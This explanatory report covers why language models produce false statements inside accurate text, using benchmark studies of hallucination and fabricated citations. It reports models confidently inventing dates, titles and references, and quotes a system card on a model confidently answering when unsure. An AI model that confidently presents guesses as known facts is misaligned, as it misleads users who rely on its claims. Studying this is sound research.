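# Why Language Models State Falsehoods in Otherwise Accurate Text

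## How a language model writes a sentence and what counts as a false statement

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, using patterns learned from a very large amount of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Most of what they write about familiar subjects is correct, but a fluent and largely accurate paragraph can still contain a made-up date, book title or person. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a *hallucination*, though the plainer term "false statement" is usually enough.

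In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular language models, none with access to web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon. A DeepSeek model gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Meta's Llama gave a third, with MIT and 2007. All three titles sound plausible for a dissertation in his field, but none of the titles or years was correct. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article in *Nature*, that such errors persist in state-of-the-art systems.

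### From a question to the next token

Suppose somebody types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and the model answers "Charles Darwin wrote it." The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows this question through a model. Software first puts the question after a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions (for instance, to answer concisely and correctly). It then cuts the combined text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with an index number. English tokens mostly match whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and becomes 27 tokens.

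Splitting text into pieces can itself cause errors. Modern models receive the word DEEPSEEK as something like D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as separate letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

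The model then converts each index number into an *embedding*, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token. Training gives tokens with similar uses similar lists, so the list for "sweet" is closer to those for "honey" and "candy" than to the one for "soup".

The lists now pass through a stack of identical-looking blocks, from 12 to 96 or more of them, in a design called the *transformer*. Each block does two main things. The *attention* layer lets each position in the text take in information from earlier positions. In a simplified form, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, use for teaching, the output at position $i$ is a weighted sum:

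$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j$$

$x_j$ is the list of numbers at position $j$, and the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is larger when the lists at positions $i$ and $j$ are more similar. Real models compare learned transformations of the lists and run many comparisons in parallel. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the position for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. In the Darwin question, the last position must draw on both "wrote" and "Origin of Species", because otherwise its list would be the same as the one at the end of any other question about an author.

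The second part of the block, the *feedforward* layer, is a small network that transforms each position's list separately. Both layers add their results to the existing list, so information accumulates from one block to the next.

Unless someone has attached a search tool or pasted in a document, the model can't look anything up about Darwin. It has to rely on its *weights*, the billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while it writes.

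At the top of the stack, the model converts the list at the last position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. Imagine a vocabulary of only four tokens, with invented scores: 4.0 for "Charles", 2.5 for "The", 1.0 for "Alfred" and −3.0 for "banana". Softmax gives "Charles" 78.5%, "The" 17.5%, "Alfred" 3.9% and "banana" less than 0.1%.

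The program then picks one token, usually by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, because always taking the most probable token produces generic, repetitive text. A setting called *temperature* divides every score before the softmax, and raising it makes improbable tokens more likely to be drawn. At a temperature of 0.5 the chance of "Alfred" falls to about 0.2%; at 2 it rises to about 13%.

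"The" would be harmless, since it could begin "The author was Charles Darwin". "Alfred" probably leads to Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently but did not write the book. With the invented scores, the model draws "Alfred" about once in 25 times at the ordinary temperature of 1, even though the true answer is twenty times as probable. A real model would favour the true answer far more strongly on so famous a question. Some false statements therefore come from unlucky draws, but these cannot be the main source, because lowering the temperature removes them and does not help a model whose most probable token is wrong.

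The model adds the chosen token to the input and repeats the calculation. After "Charles", "Darwin" is close to certain. This continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The input doesn't record whether an earlier token was nearly certain or unlikely when it was chosen.

### What pretraining rewards

A language model learns most of what its weights encode during *pretraining*, the first stage of training. The model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text, mostly web pages. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion weights, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

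The quantity that the algorithm tries to reduce is the *cross-entropy loss*. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

At each position, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, and reverses its sign. It then averages the results over the text. If the next token was "Charles" and the model had given it a probability of 78.5%, that position adds 0.24 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At 3.9%, it would add 3.24.

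This formula contains only text and probabilities, and no term in it depends on whether the text is true. If one web page in the collection states that Alfred Russel Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*, the model lowers its loss on that page by making the false sentence more probable, just as it would for a true sentence. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, contrasts ordinary classification, where each training example has a label, with pretraining, where the model gets only positive examples of fluent language and nobody has marked any statement as false.

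Truth affects a model's predictions indirectly, through what people write. People have written that Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* far more often than they have written that Wallace did, so the prediction that best fits the training text is also the correct one. This is why models are right so often. It also suggests that they should make more errors on facts that follow no pattern. Spelling and the pairing of brackets follow consistent patterns, and OpenAI notes that errors of those kinds disappear as models grow. But a pet's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about the pet. An algorithm can learn from millions of labelled photographs to tell cats from dogs, but if the photographs were labelled with the animals' birthdays, it would keep making errors however advanced it was. Kalai and colleagues build a theorem on this comparison with classification. Some philosophers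 conclude from the training objective that models are indifferent to truth, but that takes a further step, because the formula for the loss does not determine what a trained network ends up representing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whatever order the words come out in. They think people put too much blame on word-by-word generation, in which a model that has already written "Adam Kalai was born on" has to continue with some date, and will produce a bad one if it has no good one. They point out that any probability distribution over whole texts can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities, and that people also speak one word at a time. The argument is right as statistics but, as they acknowledge, it ignores computation. It leaves open how much a particular network adds to the errors by the way it stores facts,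 retrieves them and commits to a first token.

### Post-training and calibration

A *base model*, which has only been pretrained, continues text but does not reliably answer requests. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced another request, "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three steps. In *instruction tuning*, the model continues to train on next-token prediction, using requests paired with suitable responses. In *preference alignment*, people or other models choose between two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen response more probable and the rejected one less so. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's responses and rewards correct ones, mostly in mathematics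 and other areas with a clear right answer.

So the objective does eventually include correctness, for problems that a program can check. For most other factual claims the signal is weaker. A preference is a judgement that one response is better than another, and the better response can still be false. One pair in the textbook, adapted from a public dataset, answers the question of whether ketchup is a smoothie. The rejected response is "Yes". The chosen one admits ignorance, then claims that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". Jurafsky and Martin remark that many chosen answers in such datasets are not very good, but that training on them still seems to help if they are better than the rejected ones.

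Post-training also affects *calibration*, the agreement between the probabilities a model gives and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show why for a simple version of the property. If a model put systematically too much probability on the outputs it favours, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the cross-entropy loss, so training should lead to that adjustment. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this argument. The model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Jurafsky and Martin write that language models in general are not well calibrated and use words like "definitely" when they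 are wrong. This can be compatible with the GPT-4 result, because the public mostly uses models after post-training, and using a confident adverb is different from giving a token a high probability.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that gave each of the 365 days an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday would be perfectly calibrated, but any day it named would nearly always be wrong. Something similar may have happened when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The spread of answers suggests that the model gave no single date much probability, but a user who asked once would have seen one date and no sign of doubt.

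### What counts as a false statement

Current definitions of hallucination overlap but differ slightly. Jurafsky and Martin define it as generating factually incorrect text, especially text that invents people or facts. OpenAI defines it as "plausible but false statements", and the *Nature* article adds that the statements are confident. Some researchers prefer the word "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intending to deceive. They argue that a hallucination is strictly a false perception, and a model that writes a wrong date has not perceived anything.

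A deeper disagreement is over what a statement must conflict with to count as a hallucination. The field's first answer came from work on summarising and similar tasks, where the model always has a source text (*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, 2026). An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. For example, if an article reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination (*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, 2025). An *extrinsic* hallucination adds something that nobody can check against the source (*Large Language Models Hallucination*, 2025). Under this definition, an extrinsic hallucination can be true, as when a summary correctly adds the vaccine's brand name.

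This makes little sense for a chatbot answering a question with no source, so later surveys sort errors by whether the text conflicts with the world (*factuality*) or departs from the supplied text or the user's instructions (*faithfulness*). Text can meet one standard and fail the other. A model that accurately summarises a mistaken article is faithful but repeats a falsehood. If it silently corrects the mistake, its summary is true but no longer faithful.

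Researchers still use the older terms, but with different meanings. Kalai and colleagues classify the miscounted Ds as intrinsic, because the answer contradicts the user's prompt, and use "extrinsic" for conflicts with the training data or external reality. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for hallucination, separates hallucination from factuality and criticises earlier surveys for conflating them. Isabelle Augenstein and colleagues had argued for a similar separation in 2024, because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas judging hallucination requires only a comparison with the evidence the model was supposed to use.

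*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tries to combine these definitions into one. It defines a hallucination as an inaccuracy in a model's internal picture of some world that becomes visible to the user, and it requires each test to specify whether that world is a document, a database, or reality. This doesn't settle which world matters, but it shows that much of the dispute is about that choice. For example, if a model repeats a mistake that appeared many times in its training data, its statement agrees with the data but conflicts with reality. Defining hallucination as departure from the training data would exclude this case. This report uses reality as the standard, so it counts the repeated mistake as a false statement.

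False statements about the world also differ in how much of their content is made up. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates *factual inconsistency*, where the text contradicts established knowledge, from *factual fabrication*, and describes inconsistency as the most common kind. The wrong year for a real dissertation is an inconsistency. The sentence "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", another example from the 2025 taxonomy, is a fabrication because there was never any such animal. The categories can overlap, as with an invented title for a real dissertation. The distinction affects how a reader can check a statement. A reader can compare a wrong year with the right one, but a search for the Parisian Tiger turns up nothing, and the reader has to trust the search to conclude that the animal never existed.

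The explanations below mainly concern claims that a model makes from memory, with no document to copy from or contradict. "Memory" here means whatever the model's weights allow it to reproduce.

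## Which statements in a mostly accurate text turn out false

A language model writing from memory hardly ever misspells a word or breaks a rule of grammar, and it rarely gets the basic facts about a very famous person wrong. It makes mistakes much more often in dates, figures, details about lesser-known people and references to papers, and the sentences containing these mistakes read just like the accurate ones around them. Any explanation of false statements has to account for this uneven pattern. To measure it, researchers had to grade single claims instead of whole texts.

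### Checking a text claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, checked the accuracy of AI-written biographies claim by claim. They picked 183 people with Wikipedia pages and gave three AI systems the prompt "Tell me a bio of", followed by each name. A model then split every biography into *atomic claims*, short statements with one piece of information each, and human annotators corrected the split. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won a Nobel Prize in 1904" contains the claims that Curie was born in Poland, that she was a physicist, that she won a Nobel Prize and that she won it in 1904. Only the last claim is false (the year was 1903), but a grader marking the whole sentence true or false would have to mark it false.

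A second group of annotators compared each claim with English Wikipedia and marked it supported, not supported or irrelevant. For a response $y$ with the set of claims $A_y$, and a reference source $C$, the score is the supported share:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbf{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

A model's overall score is the average score of its responses, excluding those in which it declined to answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, the ChatGPT of the time 58.3%, and Perplexity AI, which searches the web before it writes, 71.5%.

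These scores count irrelevant claims as failures. Some of those claims depended on an earlier unsupported claim, and many of Perplexity's were text copied from search results about something else. Without the irrelevant claims, Perplexity would score about 85% and ChatGPT about 65%. Unsupported claims aren't always false, either. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's and found that five were matters of opinion and three were annotators' mistakes. The score also doesn't count omissions, so a short, cautious biography can score higher than a fuller one.

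All three systems are long out of date. In the same study, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported claims with unsupported ones.

### The arithmetic of a mixed text

Suppose a text makes twenty claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, and suppose the errors are independent of one another. The expected number of false claims is 20 × 0.05 = 1. The chance that the whole text is true is

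$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

So 64% of such texts contain at least one false claim, with 38% containing exactly one and 26% containing two or more. For 90% of these texts to be entirely true, each claim would need a 99.5% chance of being true. A model can therefore get nearly every claim right and still make an error in most of its longer answers.

Treating errors as independent is a simplification. If every ChatGPT sentence had contained 4.4 claims, and each claim had failed independently at the measured rate, nearly nine in ten sentences would have contained both true and false claims, but only four in ten did. Uneven sentence lengths explain part of that gap. Errors also cluster, because a model that has learned little about a person gets many things about them wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering leaves more texts free of errors and puts more errors in the others.

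A more recent model also had a higher error rate per response than per claim. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, from late 2025, on prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. According to the news site Aigazine's report on the model's *system card* (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and risks), about 0.8% of claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses had at least one major error. If each claim were wrong independently of the others, about seven claims per response would produce those figures. Many responses surely contain more than seven claims, so either the errors were concentrated in fewer responses or some were too minor to count as major.

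### Error rates in nine kinds of task

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) studied more than biographies in *HALoGEN*. They wrote 10,923 prompts in nine domains and collected about 150,000 responses from 14 models. For each domain, they built a program that splits a response into checkable units and compares each unit with a suitable reference. In computer code, for instance, the unit is the name of a package that the code imports, and the reference is the public index of Python packages.

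The model should answer the prompts in six of the domains. The prompts in the other three rest on something false or impossible, so the model should decline or point out the problem. One of these prompts asks about the famous meeting between Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, who died 25 years before Nietzsche was born. The table shows the share of units that failed the check in the responses where the model answered.

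| Domain | GPT-4 | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising news articles | 3% | 2% |
| Software packages in code | 4% | 6% |
| Simplifying a text | 5% | 8% |
| Biographies | 13% | 35% |
| Counting items and listing them | 63% | 69% |
| Yes-or-no questions with a justification | 86% | 87% |
| Scientific references for false claims | 33% (answered 48% of prompts) | 56% (answered 73%) |
| Lists of more items than exist | 65% (answered 39%) | 74% (answered 55%) |
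| Meetings between people whose lives did not overlap | answered 0% | answered 0% |

The figures vary enormously, but the highest come from questions unusually likely to produce errors. In the yes-or-no domain, the correct answer is always "yes" when the question is whether a number is prime, and always "no" when it is whether a matching US senator or a flight route exists. A model that tends to give the opposite answers would fail nearly all of these questions, so 86% doesn't describe yes-or-no questions in general. Among the lowest figures, a difference between 2% and 3% is meaningless, because the program that checks summaries agreed with human annotators only 91% of the time in a sample of 100 units.

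Different tests also give different error rates for similar models. Ravichander and colleagues took their biography subjects from an earlier study by Min and colleagues and found that 17% of GPT-3.5's claims failed. In the earlier study, human checkers had rejected about 42% of the claims made by the first ChatGPT, a close relative of GPT-3.5. The two studies used different versions of the model, and the checking method may also matter. When Min and colleagues used ChatGPT as an automatic checker, it mostly erred by accepting unsupported claims.

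### Searching the training text for the error

Ravichander and colleagues also searched large collections of pretraining text for the sources of the false claims. In a Type A error, the correct fact was in the training data but the model got it wrong. In a Type B error, the data contained the false claim, or a true one that lost its meaning out of context. In a Type C error, the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false claim. An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, the web contains both news reports and conspiracy theories about where Barack Obama was born.

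When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the text collection often contained the right one. Invented meetings between historical figures had little basis in the collection, because the two names rarely appeared in the same document. Invented software packages often had a source. Of 29 non-existent packages that Llama-3 70B imported, 21 had names that occurred in the collection. Some of these names referred to files inside one person's project, some to parts of another package, and some to packages that programmers no longer use.

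Finding a name in a collection doesn't prove that the model learned it there. Of the models in the package analysis, only OLMo had public training data, so for the others the researchers searched public collections that might resemble what those models were trained on. In OLMo's training data, they found 28 of 73 invented package names.

### Names, dates and numbers

When a detail is false, the rest of the sentence is usually correct. A third of Perplexity's 30 unsupported claims, the largest group, contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence by a few words. Perplexity correctly reported that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but gave the date as 25 November 2023 instead of November 2020. It also said the baseball player Eric Hacker was named his league's Pitcher of the Year, when the award was Pitcher of the Week.

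Summaries show a similar pattern. Ravichander and colleagues examined by hand 100 false statements from summaries written by the more capable models. In 83 of them, the model had garbled information in the source article, and in 17 it had added information from outside the article. The models often got entities (people, places, organisations) and predicates (what somebody did) wrong, but rarely made grammatical errors.

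Both samples are small, and the system was given text to work from in each, so neither tests recall from memory alone. The clearest contrast in recall is between well-known and obscure subjects. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who appear most often in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest. Claims late in a biography also failed more often than early ones.

### References to papers that do not exist

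A scientific reference combines several of the details that models get wrong: authors, a title, a journal and a year. References are also unusually easy to check, because a paper with a given title either exists or doesn't. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were entirely made up.

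Those references came straight from a model, before anyone could remove them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many remain in finished papers. The researchers took 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and in PubMed Central, an archive of mostly peer-reviewed journal articles. Software looked up each title in two large bibliographic databases and matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed entries that weren't academic works and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search of Google Scholar matched some of those.

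Some references failed such a check even before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or obscure journals, so Zhao and colleagues used those years as a baseline and counted only the excess. They can estimate the total number of invented references this way, but they can't tell which ones were invented. In August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mostly social science and law. If the trend held for the rest of the year, these four collections alone gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025.

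Most of the arXiv papers with invented references had reference lists that were nearly all real. The share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with half or more unmatched rose by only 0.1. These lists resemble the mixed texts above, though the researchers also shaped them by finding many references themselves and presumably deleting some false ones. The link to language models is statistical. ArXiv subfields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use also had more non-existent references (a correlation of 0.44). Checks by other people caught few of the errors. In a sample of bioRxiv preprints, 85.3% of the unmatched references were still there in the journal version.

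Invented references also differ slightly from real ones. Their listed authors are less likely to match existing researchers, but those who do match tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than authors listed in comparable real references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 references from ten models, found that invented references list fewer authors. It also found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models gave the same reference. It seems that different models often recall the same real paper but seldom invent the same false one, just as three chatbots gave Adam Kalai three different titles for his dissertation.

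The audit concludes that requests for references lead models to fabricate them, because the models gave no formal references in 3,030 responses to prompts that didn't ask for any. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because a response without references can't contain a fabricated one, and the responses may have contained other false statements.

### Current models and three denominators

Models have improved a great deal since these studies. *AA-Omniscience*, a test of recall without web search or documents, is a good place to see by how much. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, wrote its 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. The answers are short and exact, mostly names, dates, numbers and places. The researchers instruct the model to answer only if it is confident, and tell it that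 declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ the partly correct ones, $i$ the incorrect ones and $a$ the questions that the model declined. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. Both can be high at once. A model that answers 99 of 100 questions correctly and the other one wrongly has an accuracy of 99% and a hallucination rate of 100%.

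A third measure, the net score, subtracts the percentage of incorrect answers from the percentage of correct ones. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision without the questions that had become too easy, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, and it declined the other 9% or answered them partly correctly. Its hallucination rate, the share of incorrect answers among the 21% of questions it did not answer correctly, is about 57%.

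The last column below uses yet another denominator, the answers that were fully right or wrong. The wrong-answer percentages follow from the published figures.

| Model and test version | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (v1) | 16% | 22% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5, high effort (v1) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
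| Claude Fable 5.1 (v1) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |

Haiku had a low hallucination rate because it often declined to answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. To judge whether to believe an answer, a reader needs the last column, since the hallucination rate can lead to the opposite conclusion.

Models that attempt more questions tend to give more right answers and more wrong ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 but also gave more wrong answers, so their net scores were level. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model also gave more right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on questions answered from memory, with a slightly lower net score. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model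 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

Google's models show how far the tendency to guess can change. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, another test of short factual answers, rose from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro also took the lead on AA-Omniscience, with a net score of 13. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that it was only 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, which implies a hallucination rate well above 80%. Two versions of Gemini 4 now have the lowest hallucination rate of any model on the revised test, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%, so a low rate evidently doesn't require wide knowledge.

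None of these percentages applies directly to an ordinary conversation. Jackson and colleagues kept only questions that were hard for leading models, whereas OpenAI's 0.8% for GPT-5.2 comes from the kinds of questions people usually ask. Outsiders also have difficulty comparing developers' own figures. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) quoted two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that the model's system card does not always properly explain how the company ran its tests.

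## How similar contexts produce plausible but wrong details

A language model handles similar contexts in similar ways. This lets it write a sensible biography of somebody who barely appears in its training data, but it may also be why some of the details are false. A detail that was true of similar people fits the sentence just as well as the correct one.

### From similar words to similar predictions

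Words that people use in similar ways get similar embeddings during pretraining. "Uppsala" and "Lund", for example, both name Swedish university towns, and both often follow "was born in" and "the University of". Longer pieces of text can also get similar representations. By the model's last block, the list of numbers at the final position reflects the whole text so far. This list will be much the same after "The Swedish botanist Elsa Norrby was born in" as after "The Swedish chemist Karin Ek was born in" (both people are invented), unless the model has learned something about one of them.

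The model then turns that list, $h$, into scores. It has another list, $u_i$, for every token in its vocabulary, and the score of token $i$ is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying their matching numbers and adding up the results:

$$z_i = u_i \cdot h$$

After the softmax, the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens $a$ and $b$ is

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = e^{(u_a - u_b)\cdot h}$$

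The lists for "Uppsala" and "Lund" differ only slightly, so the exponent stays near zero and the two towns get nearly equal probabilities, unless $h$ contains something that lines up with that difference, such as information about where Norrby was born. Without that information, $h$ can still favour Swedish towns over French towns, verbs and punctuation marks, because those differences are large and the context is enough to tell them apart. So a model can predict what kind of word comes next without being able to predict which one.

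### A botanist born in the wrong town

Suppose that Norrby was born in Växjö, and that the training data mentions her a few times, mostly in connection with mosses. Asked for a short biography, the model begins: "Elsa Norrby was a Swedish botanist who studied mosses. She was born in". To keep things simple, treat every town name as a single token. The probabilities, which are also invented, might look like this:

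| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stockholm | 19% |
| Gothenburg | 11% |
| Uppsala | 9% |
| Lund | 7% |
| Malmö | 6% |
| Växjö (the true answer) | 3% |
| Other Swedish towns, each 3% or less | 42% |
| Anything else | 3% |

The model predicts the kind of place well, giving Swedish towns 97% of the probability, but it has a 94% chance of naming a wrong Swedish town. Lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the model then writes "Stockholm" nearly every time. A sentence like "She was born in Uppsala" is fluent and plausible but false.

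The model might next write "She grew up speaking Swedish", which is true, and it produces this sentence in the same way. It doesn't need to have learned anything about Norrby's childhood, since nearly every Swedish botanist grew up speaking Swedish. The context is enough to predict her language but not her town, yet the model writes both sentences in the same tone.

The loss at this word shows why training can leave a model in this position. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 11.5. Giving Växjö a probability of 3% lowers the loss to 3.5, and giving it 90% would lower it to 0.1. The general pattern therefore provides about 70% of the available improvement, and the model can learn it from any Swedish biography. The rest depends on a fact that helps with only one person.

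Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) got results very like this table from a real model. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, they tested BERT, an early Google model that fills in a missing word, on sentences such as "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" followed by a blank. BERT's five most probable answers for Conti's birthplace were all Italian cities, and Rome was as probable as Florence, the correct answer.

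Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, suspected that BERT owed many of its correct answers to hints in names. It correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Albanian for Orane Demazis, another French-speaking actor. The researchers then removed every question where the name contained the answer (Apple makes the Apple Watch) or where BERT associated a person's first name or surname with the right language or place. The smaller version of BERT had answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly, but it answered only 20.2% of the remaining ones correctly. Most of that drop came from removing questions with the answer in the name, and only about two points came from removing those with subtler hints in people's names. The researchers also tested a version in which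 they replaced each name with a single list of numbers derived from Wikipedia, which identifies the person or thing without spelling out its name. For that version, removing the same questions lowered the score only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

The problem found with BERT, a tiny model by current standards, applies to any test of recall. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) lists guessing from a person's name among the shortcuts that can produce correct answers, so a model can give someone's correct birthplace without having stored it.

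### Learning the kind of answer first

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process during training. They trained a small transformer (8 layers and 44 million weights, not counting embeddings) on biographies of invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. For each person, they kept some sentence patterns out of the training text and tested the model on those, so it couldn't succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

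They also calculated the best loss that a model could reach without knowing anything about individuals. Such a model would predict each birthplace in proportion to how common it was, and its average loss would be the *entropy* of the birthplaces,

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the share of people born in place $v$. With 50 equally common birthplaces, for example, $H$ is 3.9.

The model reached this level quickly and then stayed there. It began to learn who was born where only after this plateau, which lasted almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. During the plateau, like the model writing about Elsa Norrby, it produced the right kind of answer in the right proportions but did not match answers to particular people. Its attention layers help explain the delay. Early in training, when the model predicted a birthplace, it gave little weight to the person's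 name compared with the surrounding words. The weight on the name rose during the plateau. When the researchers trained a fresh model and supplied it with attention patterns from a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who had never appeared in training. At first, the predictions for these strangers followed the general proportions, which is the best anyone could do without knowing the person. But as the models learned facts about the people in the training data, they began to give confident wrong answers about the strangers. One plausible guess is that an unfamiliar name partly resembles familiar ones and triggers information stored for them. A model that lacks a fact can therefore spread probability thinly over many towns, as in the Norrby example, or concentrate it on one wrong town. The models were still less confident about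 strangers than about people they had learned about, and this difference could help determine when a model should decline to answer.

### True and false conclusions from the same association

Filling gaps by similarity produces right answers as well as wrong ones, so training a model to stop doing it would also suppress correct inferences. A model that learns that somebody lives in Paris, for example, can usually conclude that the person speaks French, even if no text mentions it.

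Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, compared useful and useless conclusions of this kind in five open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They trained the models further on text about invented people who lived in five cities. The text gave everyone's city, but gave the language spoken for only a fifth of the people. They then tested whether the models would assign each city's language to the rest of its residents. Other versions paired facts that had no sensible connection: country with programming language, profession with colour, and sport with kind of music. Another version paired the cities with the wrong languages, so that Parisians might speak Japanese.

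The researchers measured the expected answer's rank among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. Five of the ten were the right kind of answer, so a model that recognised only the kind would rank the expected answer 2 on average.

| Model | City and true language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
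| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models extended the true association almost perfectly. They usually extended the arbitrary associations too, but less reliably, and Qwen's score of 4.55 is no better than ordering the ten candidates at random. Four examples per group could be enough. Huang and colleagues point out that the true association had an advantage because the models had already learned it in pretraining.

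They also analysed a transformer with a single attention layer to find out why so few examples suffice. Many settings of the weights fit the training text equally well, and the usual training algorithm tends towards a simple one, meaning one with a small *nuclear norm* (the sum of a matrix's singular values). In the simple solution, the model uses one link to French for everyone who lives in Paris, so it also applies that link to any new person described as living there. Training tends to produce these shared links whether or not they make sense.

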